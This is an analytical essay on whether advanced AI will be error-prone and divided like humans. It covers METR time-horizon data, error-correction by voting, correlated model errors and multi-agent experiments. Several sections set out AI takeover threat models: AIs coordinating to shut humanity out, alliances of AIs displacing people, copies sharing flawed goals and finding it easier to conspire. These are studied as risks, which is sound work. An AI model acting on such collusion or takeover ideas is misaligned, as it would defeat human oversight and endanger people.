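# Whether advanced AI will be as prone to factionalism and error as humans, and what follows for singularity scenarios

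## The argument and the scenarios it opposes

Singularity scenarios are forecasts in which artificial intelligence improves itself faster than people can follow, and in which AI systems, or whoever commands them, come to control the world. A common objection is that clever people make mistakes, quarrel and split into factions, and so do the firms, armies and states they build. If advanced AIs resemble people in this, nobody should expect runaway progress or a united machine government. This objection combines several claims, which bear on scenarios that can happen separately.

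### Runaway progress, a single power, and loss of control

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the next round of research. An intelligence explosion happens when this process speeds up, so that each gain in capability brings the next one sooner. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI could wipe out humanity, quotes this passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treats self-improvement as a form of reinvestment and asks how much extra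 thinking power a mind gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else.

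In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people did not intend overpower humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the different ways writers picture this, from a monolithic AI that cooperates until it suddenly strikes to a slow transfer in which AIs replace people in one economic, political and social function after another. A takeover need not end in a singleton, since several AIs could divide the world between them, and a singleton could also form without a takeover, as in the example of the democratic world republic.

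"An AI" can mean a model, an instance or an agent. A model is the trained system, a large file of numbers produced by training. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own context (the text and data in front of it). An agent is an AI that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as writing and running code, and may consist of one instance or many working together. The person or organisation an AI acts for is its principal. One model can run as thousands of instances at once, for thousands of principals who want incompatible things, so the question of whether AIs will be united can't be answered without specifying which of these units it refers to.

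Good had noticed the difficulty before he wrote his famous paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He thought there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Yet he also supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. People who write about the subject still disagree about whether rival machines would fight or combine.

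### The premises, and who defends them

Written out, the objection has three premises:

1. Advanced AIs will make mistakes as people do.
2. They will disagree and form factions as people do, a faction being a group of AIs that act together and against other AIs.
3. An intelligence explosion, or AI control of the world, needs AIs that are reliable and united.

Hardly anyone defends this exact combination of claims. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), starts from the nature of intelligence, which he takes to be many kinds of thinking rather than a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other respects. Engineers cannot optimise every dimension of a design at once, so on Kelly's view a mind that does everything will be worse at each particular task than a mind specialised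 for it. He also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. He coins the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thought holds progress back. He objects that cells metabolise at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects many new varieties of mind to appear, in something more like the Cambrian explosion of animal forms than a nuclear explosion.

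In 2017 Kelly could find no measure on which AI performance doubled at a regular interval, but there is one now. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Amadori and colleagues cite its finding that this length doubled every seven months, and METR's later measurements show it doubling even faster. Task length is not intelligence, so Kelly's doubt about a single scale still stands. So does his point about experiments, which people who expect an intelligence explosion largely accept. But Kelly is an odd source for the objection that AIs will err and quarrel as people do, because he holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks AI minds will be alien and that their alienness will be their chief asset.

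The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that because every human has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs, anyone who claims that an artificial general intelligence will have neither needs a very good reason. This is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that flaws will exist. titotal goes on to argue that developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its job and leave the others, just as Bobby Fischer could believe conspiracy theories without harming his chess. Nobody builds an AI to conquer the planet, so we should expect it to make mistakes if it tries. Nor can an AI simply debug itself, because the reasoning it uses to correct errors is also flawed. Someone who starts out certain that the earth is flat, for example, will explain away each new photograph.

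One can answer that developers do train for the abilities a conqueror would need. They want AIs that can plan, persuade, write secure and insecure code, and run large organisations, and these skills overlap with those needed to seize power far more than skill at chess overlaps with sound political views. titotal also argues, without relying on AI blunders, that the strongest AI may be a confederation of specialists under a manager whom people can replace, just as a team of the best runner, cyclist and swimmer will beat the best triathlete. Whether it would be depends on how far general-purpose systems keep improving at everything together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

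Wolf Tivy makes the boldest case that advanced AI would be divided in *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in Palladium, where he is editor-at-large. He argues that no mind or state can stay unified for long, however intelligent, and that an agent that took over the world would lose both its coherence and its values. The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AIs may become powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against people, because they would develop within human society, each serving some person or firm and subject to society's laws and property rules.

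On the other side, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and suggests that surveillance and similar technology might then make the arrangement permanent. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, has argued that AIs could coordinate far better than people can, in the extreme case by merging into one agent with a mixture of their goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AIs no cleverer than people could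 defeat humanity if enough of them acted together.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

People who accept the objection tend to conclude that progress will not run away, that no AI or alliance of AIs will gain control, and that people will therefore be safe. But some of these conclusions could be true and others false.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base a recent case for runaway progress on the total amount of research labour, without mentioning a united AI. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the combined total grows much faster. This holds whether the AIs belong to one company or to ten hostile ones, and human science has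 always come from rival laboratories whose researchers make mistakes.

So disagreement alone does not prevent an explosion, but wasted work might. How much waste it would take depends on where the growth comes from. Suppose that each unit of improvement AIs make enables them to make *k* further units. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, which levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below one and otherwise grows without limit. If errors and quarrels waste a fifth of the work, a *k* of 1.5 falls to 1.2 and the explosion continues. If they waste two fifths, *k* falls to 0.9 and the total levels off at ten times the first improvement. But when the growth comes from outside the loop, because companies keep buying more chips, the same kind of waste only delays progress. If AI labour grows tenfold a year, losing nine tenths of it causes a delay of one year. Showing that AIs are imperfect is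 therefore not enough to establish that progress will not run away. One must also show that the losses are large, or that they grow as AI labour grows.

Controlling the world does require unity, but less than the objection assumes. Bostrom says that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many agents with very different goals, as a liberal democracy does, provided that something at the top settles their disputes. Disagreement among AIs is therefore not evidence against a singleton. The objector needs the stronger claim that no arrangement could keep the disagreements in check. The Palladium essay makes that claim, so it poses a more serious challenge to the singleton than the general observation that agents disagree. Even if the claim is right, it rules out only lasting control. An alliance of AIs could still hold together long enough to displace humanity and then collapse into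 war.

An AI that tried to seize power would only have to be reliable enough to beat the people and other AIs that tried to stop it. Human conquerors have often blundered and fought among themselves, but still won when their opponents were weaker or even more divided.

The inference to safety is the weakest of the three, and the Palladium essay best shows why. It argues that no singleton can last, but also that "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction," because the new forms of life would compete under the law of the jungle and people would be among the losers. Inferring that people will be safe because AIs are divided requires the extra premise that some of the AIs would protect humanity, or at least that their rivalry would leave room for it. Hanson offers grounds for that premise, which division alone does not provide.

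Other dangers involve no AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whichever people control the most advanced AI, new bioweapons, and drone swarms, all of which a divided world may find harder to prevent. AI mistakes can also be deadly. Although optimistic that humanity will avoid extinction, titotal imagines a flawed AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it, and counts on the regulation that would follow.

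### What "as prone as humans" can mean

The comparison with people is vague in an important way because it does not distinguish between how often AIs err or quarrel, how they do so, whether they all do so at once, and how easily someone can correct the problem.

Error frequency, which seems the most straightforward measure, depends on whether errors are counted per task or per day. An AI that errs as often per task as a person but works a hundred times as fast makes a hundred times as many errors a day, while getting through a hundred times as much work. Only the rate per task is relevant to the quality of its research.

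Two minds can also make mistakes equally often but on different tasks. A person who can plan a merger will rarely miscount the chairs in the room, but an AI that can plan one might. Similarly, AIs could quarrel as often as humans do but for different reasons. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would resent low tribal status as primates do, and saw the danger in competition for scarce resources. If that is right, AIs may well come into conflict, but human history will be a poor guide to what starts or ends their conflicts.

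It is easy to overlook whether failures coincide, because people's failures usually coincide only in part. If three reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time and their lapses are independent, a majority misses it only 2.8% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure stays at 10%, even with a thousand more copies. Errors that several AIs make on the same questions are called correlated errors. They support the objection's point about error but weaken its point about factionalism. A shared flaw slows research because no copy catches what the others miss. But copies that share a flaw in their goals have less to disagree about, so they could find it easier to conspire.

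Faults may also be easier to correct in AI than in people. Correcting a bad habit in a profession means correcting it in each member, and some feuds continue after everyone who remembers the cause has died. A developer who finds a fault in a model can retrain it once and replace every instance. This is a large advantage when it works, but someone has to notice the fault, and whoever has the power to change the model has to want to. An AI as error-prone as a person in its first month could be far less so by its sixth, or it could pass an unnoticed error on to all its successors.

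### Reasons to expect likeness, and reasons to expect difference

Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models probably pick up some human habits of thought, including bad ones. This is stronger evidence that models will make the same kinds of mistakes as humans than that they will make them as often. A model can learn a common fallacy from its training text and still commit it less often than the people who wrote that text.

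Any mind has limited knowledge and computing power, and many real problems are too hard for any physically possible computer to solve exactly. In titotal's example, solving the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for even a handful of atoms would take more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe. An AI must therefore approximate, as physicists do, and test its approximations against the world, so it will always make some errors. But this doesn't determine how much it will err, and it gives no reason to expect the same amount of error as in humans.

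The need to divide labour is the main reason to expect factions. A large undertaking needs specialists, and specialists develop their own interests. The Palladium essay observes that armies, intelligence agencies and industries each have their own politics even when they agree on ultimate values. Size itself may also be a problem. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. He was not persuaded, because he thought the evidence for this had better explanations.

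Some facts about software that have no human parallel count against all this. A developer can copy a model exactly, so a million workers can start with the same knowledge and dispositions, which no army or church has ever managed. The copies can then drift apart as they receive different instructions and serve different principals. Speed helps with coordination as well as work. Good pointed out that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could exchange information fast enough to act as one.

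The last difference is that people, or other AIs, can inspect and rewrite an AI's mind. An AI might use this to remove its own faults or to show a rival that it means to keep a bargain. But a thief or an enemy can also rewrite an AI's mind, a danger that humans have never faced with their own generals.

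## How mistakes build up over long tasks, and when checking removes them

A small error rate can ruin a long piece of work. If each step goes right 99% of the time, a hundred steps will all go right only 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never will. A sceptic can therefore grant that AIs rarely make a mistake on a single step and still expect them to fail at anything as large as a research programme. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on how many mistakes someone catches before they do damage.

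### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest account of how success falls. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, a fatal error being one from which it does not recover. The minutes are those a skilled person would need, however quickly the AI works. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the same curve as radioactive decay. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

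2^(−*t*/*h*)

and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work simply by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday and Tuesday.

The model also converts one time horizon into another. The formula gives an 80% chance of success when *t* is 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every four months, the delay would be about two years.

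The early data roughly fitted the constant-hazard model. METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the predicted 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise. But the differences all run in the same direction, with 80% horizons shorter than predicted. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

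The half-life model fits later AI models less well. In December 2025 METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

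### Why reliable work is shorter than the model predicts

A wide gap between the two horizons means that agents fail at short tasks, and succeed at very long ones, more often than a constant hazard would suggest. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a slightly more general formula that replaces *t*/*h* in the exponent with (*t*/*h*) raised to a power κ. The curve is the same as Ord's when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1 the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

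Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and this changed Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post of February 2026, withdrew the constant hazard and reported values of around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. The size of κ makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon, as these success rates calculated from the formula show:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical AI agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
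|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On this reading, compounding error is less of a barrier to very long tasks than it first appears, but more of one to doing short tasks dependably. Even so, a κ of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above the measured 27. Ord had expected the model's κ to be closer to the human one and said he was puzzled that it was not.

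However, the measured hazard can fall across a collection of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is ten hours on the easy half of the tasks and one hour on the hard half. Its 50% horizon over the whole collection is 2.6 hours. The half-life model then predicts an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, but the true figure is 38 minutes. The longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones, so agents seem to become less likely to fail as they work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

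*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that the problem is general. Whenever METR's fitted curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, exactly the same curve can be produced by a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or by a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. No amount of further data of this type could distinguish the two mixtures.

METR's repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once. Completing the one-hour task twice is harder if the hazard falls during a task, because the second attempt repeats the beginning, where failure is most likely, and easier if the hazard rises. Zhao made this comparison and found no model whose 95% interval lay wholly on the side of a falling hazard. For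 the five strongest models in METR's older data, the intervals lay wholly on the side of a rising hazard. In the newer data, this result depends on where the human times came from, and it disappears for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The comparison assumes that separate attempts fail independently and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Neither assumption can be checked with the data. A rising hazard might mean that early mistakes compound, or only that the difficulty of tasks for AIs grows faster than the time people need to do them. Still, the evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on is much weaker than it looked in February.

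There is better evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure behind a 50% success rate is therefore consistent, and only part of it is error-incoherence, the inconsistency between one attempt and the next.

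This both weakens and strengthens the argument from compounding. If an AI always gets every part of a long project right, adding more such parts doesn't make the project more likely to fail. But if the AI never gets one part right, the project will fail on every attempt.

### How far to trust the horizons

Measurement error may explain some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain, and according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this noise tends to lower 80% horizons and, for the strongest models, raise 50% horizons. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty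 for AIs hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so a slight change in an agent's success rate would move it a lot.

The longest time horizons are difficult to measure because there are too few hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The journalist Timothy Lee reported soon afterwards that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

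The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the final results. Doubling times were found to change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

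In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, argues that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. He is right that such a graph can't show how close an AI is to dependable work. But in METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. As long as the two grow at about the same rate, a stricter threshold only delays the date when AIs meet it on a given task. Nobody has good data on 99% success. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and that the measurements don't favour either curve.

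In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI ability, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

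Figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI support the same conclusion. Using these figures, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AIs complete with 80% success at these companies are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. He adds that at OpenAI, the length of these tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Naam left out Anthropic almost entirely because it had not published comparable figures, so his case rests on two companies. But his explanation for the gap agrees with METR's own caution that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

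### What checking can do

All these figures describe an agent working alone. People make errors too, but they build aircraft and run hospitals by having others check the work. In the half-life model, if checkers catch 90% of the errors that would otherwise make the task fail, the hazard falls to a tenth and the horizon grows tenfold. If they catch 99%, the horizon grows a hundredfold, so a modest improvement in a good checker can greatly extend the length of task an agent can complete.

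The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if each judge is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. With eleven independent checkers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

This calculation depends heavily on the checkers making independent errors, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. If all eleven fail together on a tenth of the questions, each can still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 90% of the time. Similarly, if all the checkers miss the same tenth of the fatal errors in a long task, checking can make the horizon at most ten times longer.

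The most striking demonstration of error correction so far uses a children's puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that language models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but that their performance collapsed with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models solved it with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

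They did it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, by having each call to the model produce only one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had come up three more times than any other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers are all the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

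1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model errs once in a thousand moves, taking a single answer per move would lead to about a thousand errors over the million-move puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes cuts this to about one error, and a lead of three leaves about one chance in a thousand of any error at all. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion moves would need a lead of just four for the same chance of error. This contradicts the sceptic's view that every extra step makes failure more likely and that preventing this would take a lot of extra computation.

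Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. During the full puzzle, however, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Very long or badly formatted answers were a warning sign of error, apparently because the model had gone wrong early on and then reasoned in circles. Meyerson and colleagues had the system discard such answers and draw new ones, which removed some of the shared errors. One move still took eighteen rounds of voting.

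Several features of the puzzle made success easier. The experimenters knew in advance what counted as a step, and they supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Two answers either matched exactly or didn't, so votes were easy to count, and the known solution let the experimenters measure the error rate beforehand. Most long projects have none of these features. METR excludes tasks that split into independent pieces, and its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

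Voting soon becomes impractical when work can't be divided into such small pieces. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that takes a hundred steps at a time produces a flawless sequence in only 37% of attempts, and the flawed sequences rarely match each other. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to reach a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

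Isolating each step has another drawback. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the same approach on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping puzzles, points out that an agent given only the current position can't be misled by clutter from earlier steps, but it also has no history to show that the position is already wrong. Once a mistake gets through a vote, every later agent builds on it.

Agents that keep their history can sometimes recover without a vote. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and by a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. It still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. An agent can fix a program that crashes far more easily than a research plan that is unpromising.

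### How often AIs make the same mistake

How well a system of checks works therefore depends on how often the checkers make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which means that a better checker makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to share its remaining ones with other checkers.

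Copies of one model resemble each other still more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of the company's Claude models. When thirty agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, eighteen gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half chose one of two programming projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another.

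A shared title does no harm, but the same habit can overwhelm a system. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with programs that retried up to thirty times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Trying harder made some sense for each agent alone, but it failed because they all did it. Some people would have done the same, but others would have waited, complained or given up.

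These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and makers. This variation should help with branch names and queues, but it will help less with mistakes that come from training, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

Checkers must also judge what other agents tell them. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts gave it overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable, but it could have found the liar by noticing contradictions. Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer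 models generally did better.

Another of Anthropic's tests used a hidden profile, a problem psychologists devised to study human committees. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among them. The group could succeed only if each agent mentioned what it alone knew and the others took it seriously. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

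So in this test the agents failed as a group at a problem that each could have solved alone. Human groups fail in much the same way, by dwelling on what everyone knows and dropping the one fact that doesn't fit. The obvious remedies for the failures in the two tests also conflict, because an agent that trusts its colleagues less will be harder to deceive but quicker to ignore a colleague who is the only one who is right. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that better judgment can ease the conflict, though this is evidence from one model, tested by the company that made it.

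### How AI error compares with human error

The data don't support the idea that AIs have a fixed error rate close to the human one. In METR's original study, skilled people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and several AIs now match that success rate on longer tasks. People did hold up better as tasks got longer. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, whereas a constant chance of failing per hour would have left them with 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives.) Some of this apparent stamina may come from pooling people of different abilities, which produces the same kind of curve as mixing easy and hard tasks. The human error rate also stays roughly the same from year to year, whereas an AI's hourly failure rate halves each time its horizon doubles. An objection based on how often AIs err this year may therefore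 not apply to models released two years later.

AI mistakes are only partly like ours. Groups of agents overlook facts that only some members know, as committees do, and confused agents become more confused as they reason. But GPT-5 solved some tasks every time and the rest never, which looks less human. A person who can do one two-hour programming task can usually make some progress on another. AIs also lag furthest behind people on tasks whose answers are hard to check. This gives reason to doubt that AIs will direct their own research, because choosing a promising question is one of those tasks.

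AIs differ most from humans in how widely they share their mistakes. A hospital that asks for a second opinion relies on the second doctor having had different teachers and patients. A second copy of the same model is a much less useful check, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a rival company's model may not be independent enough either. Checks that don't depend on any model's opinion, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a physical experiment, work better. They let AIs correct many errors with little effort even if every copy makes the same ones, but nobody has yet found such checks for much of research.

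## Whether a single AI holds to one set of goals

Catching mistakes helps an AI only if it keeps pursuing the same goal. If its goal changes halfway through a project, or if different parts of it pursue different goals, the project can fail even if the AI carries out every step perfectly. Such an AI could also split into factions, even without a rival AI. Wolf Tivy argues in a Palladium essay that every mind, however intelligent, has goals that shift or conflict in this way. Writers who expect an AI takeover usually assume that a capable AI would have stable, unified goals.

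### Tivy's case against lasting unity

Tivy points out that a superintelligent agent sent out to run the world on people's behalf would have to keep its original goals and remain one agent, so that, for example, its data centres in the eastern and western United States never ended up in an armed dispute. He gives three reasons to think that no agent could do this.

An agent that succeeds changes the world in which its values made sense. Tivy thinks the American idea of liberty, for example, was clear enough in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous and in some ways harmful because it succeeded. People cope by letting their values shift and hoping the new ones suit the new conditions. An agent with orders to protect particular values can't do that without failing at its job.

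A large mind also has to divide its work, and the parts acquire interests of their own. Tivy adds that thinking can't settle some disagreements. For example, the only way to learn whether heavy industry or self-replicating nanotechnology works better may be to build both, and the two systems would then compete for space and resources. Once the mind rules the world, no outside enemy forces its parts to cooperate. A central authority that tried to control them would either lose touch with their work or absorb so much of their conflict that it lost its coherence too.

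Finally, no system can fully model itself. As evidence, Tivy cites several theorems of logic and the experience of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals and did not find one.

### Does the human evidence carry over?

The argument from success shows that an agent will sometimes have to reinterpret its goals, which is different from losing them. Parents still love their children after learning that children are made of atoms. Other values do collapse, as when people stop believing in a rain god and can no longer try to appease it. We don't know which kind an AI's goals would resemble. An agent could also change its goals completely and remain a single agent. The United States has changed its understanding of liberty several times and is still one country, although it once had to fight a civil war to stay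 united.

Tivy also assumes that the world keeps changing quickly. States have to change because their rivals do, but a singleton has no rivals, so it could slow down whenever change threatened its goals.

The evidence about specialised parts comes mostly from human institutions. Officials defend their ministry's budget partly because they have careers and friends to protect, and evolution gave them such concerns long before they joined. A copy of an AI that runs the power grid has no career to protect, so it will defend the grid's budget only if something in its training or instructions leads it to. That could easily happen, since developers reward agents for completing their assigned tasks, and almost any task goes better with more computing power.

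The human body is a more encouraging precedent than a ministry. Its trillions of specialised cells mostly cooperate for decades, because they carry nearly the same genes and can pass them on only through the body as a whole. This cooperation sometimes fails, as in cancer. Tivy allows an exception for systems whose values come directly from the need to survive and reproduce, which include the body. But the cells cooperate because they share an interest, and copies of an AI could share one too, provided that their goal concerns the world and not what happens to each copy.

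### What the theorems rule out

A program can contain its own complete source code, so in one sense a system can model itself completely. But it can't have a method that always predicts what it will do without running its code. This limits planning, but it doesn't cause goals to change.

The more serious difficulty is self-trust. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. So it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

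In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an AI that rewrites itself. Their agent acts only when it has proved the action safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs to prove that anything the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules out that proof because the two share the same axioms. The agent can give such a proof for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can then do the same only for one with weaker axioms still.

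This is an obstacle to one kind of proof, but it doesn't show that the successor's goals will drift or that the agent would be wrong to build it. People carry out plans they made the day before, even though no one has proved that human reasoning is sound. An agent that accepts strong evidence in place of proof doesn't face this obstacle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, given enough time, comes to trust its own future probabilities without contradicting itself. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that the theorems don't rule out all forms of self-trust.

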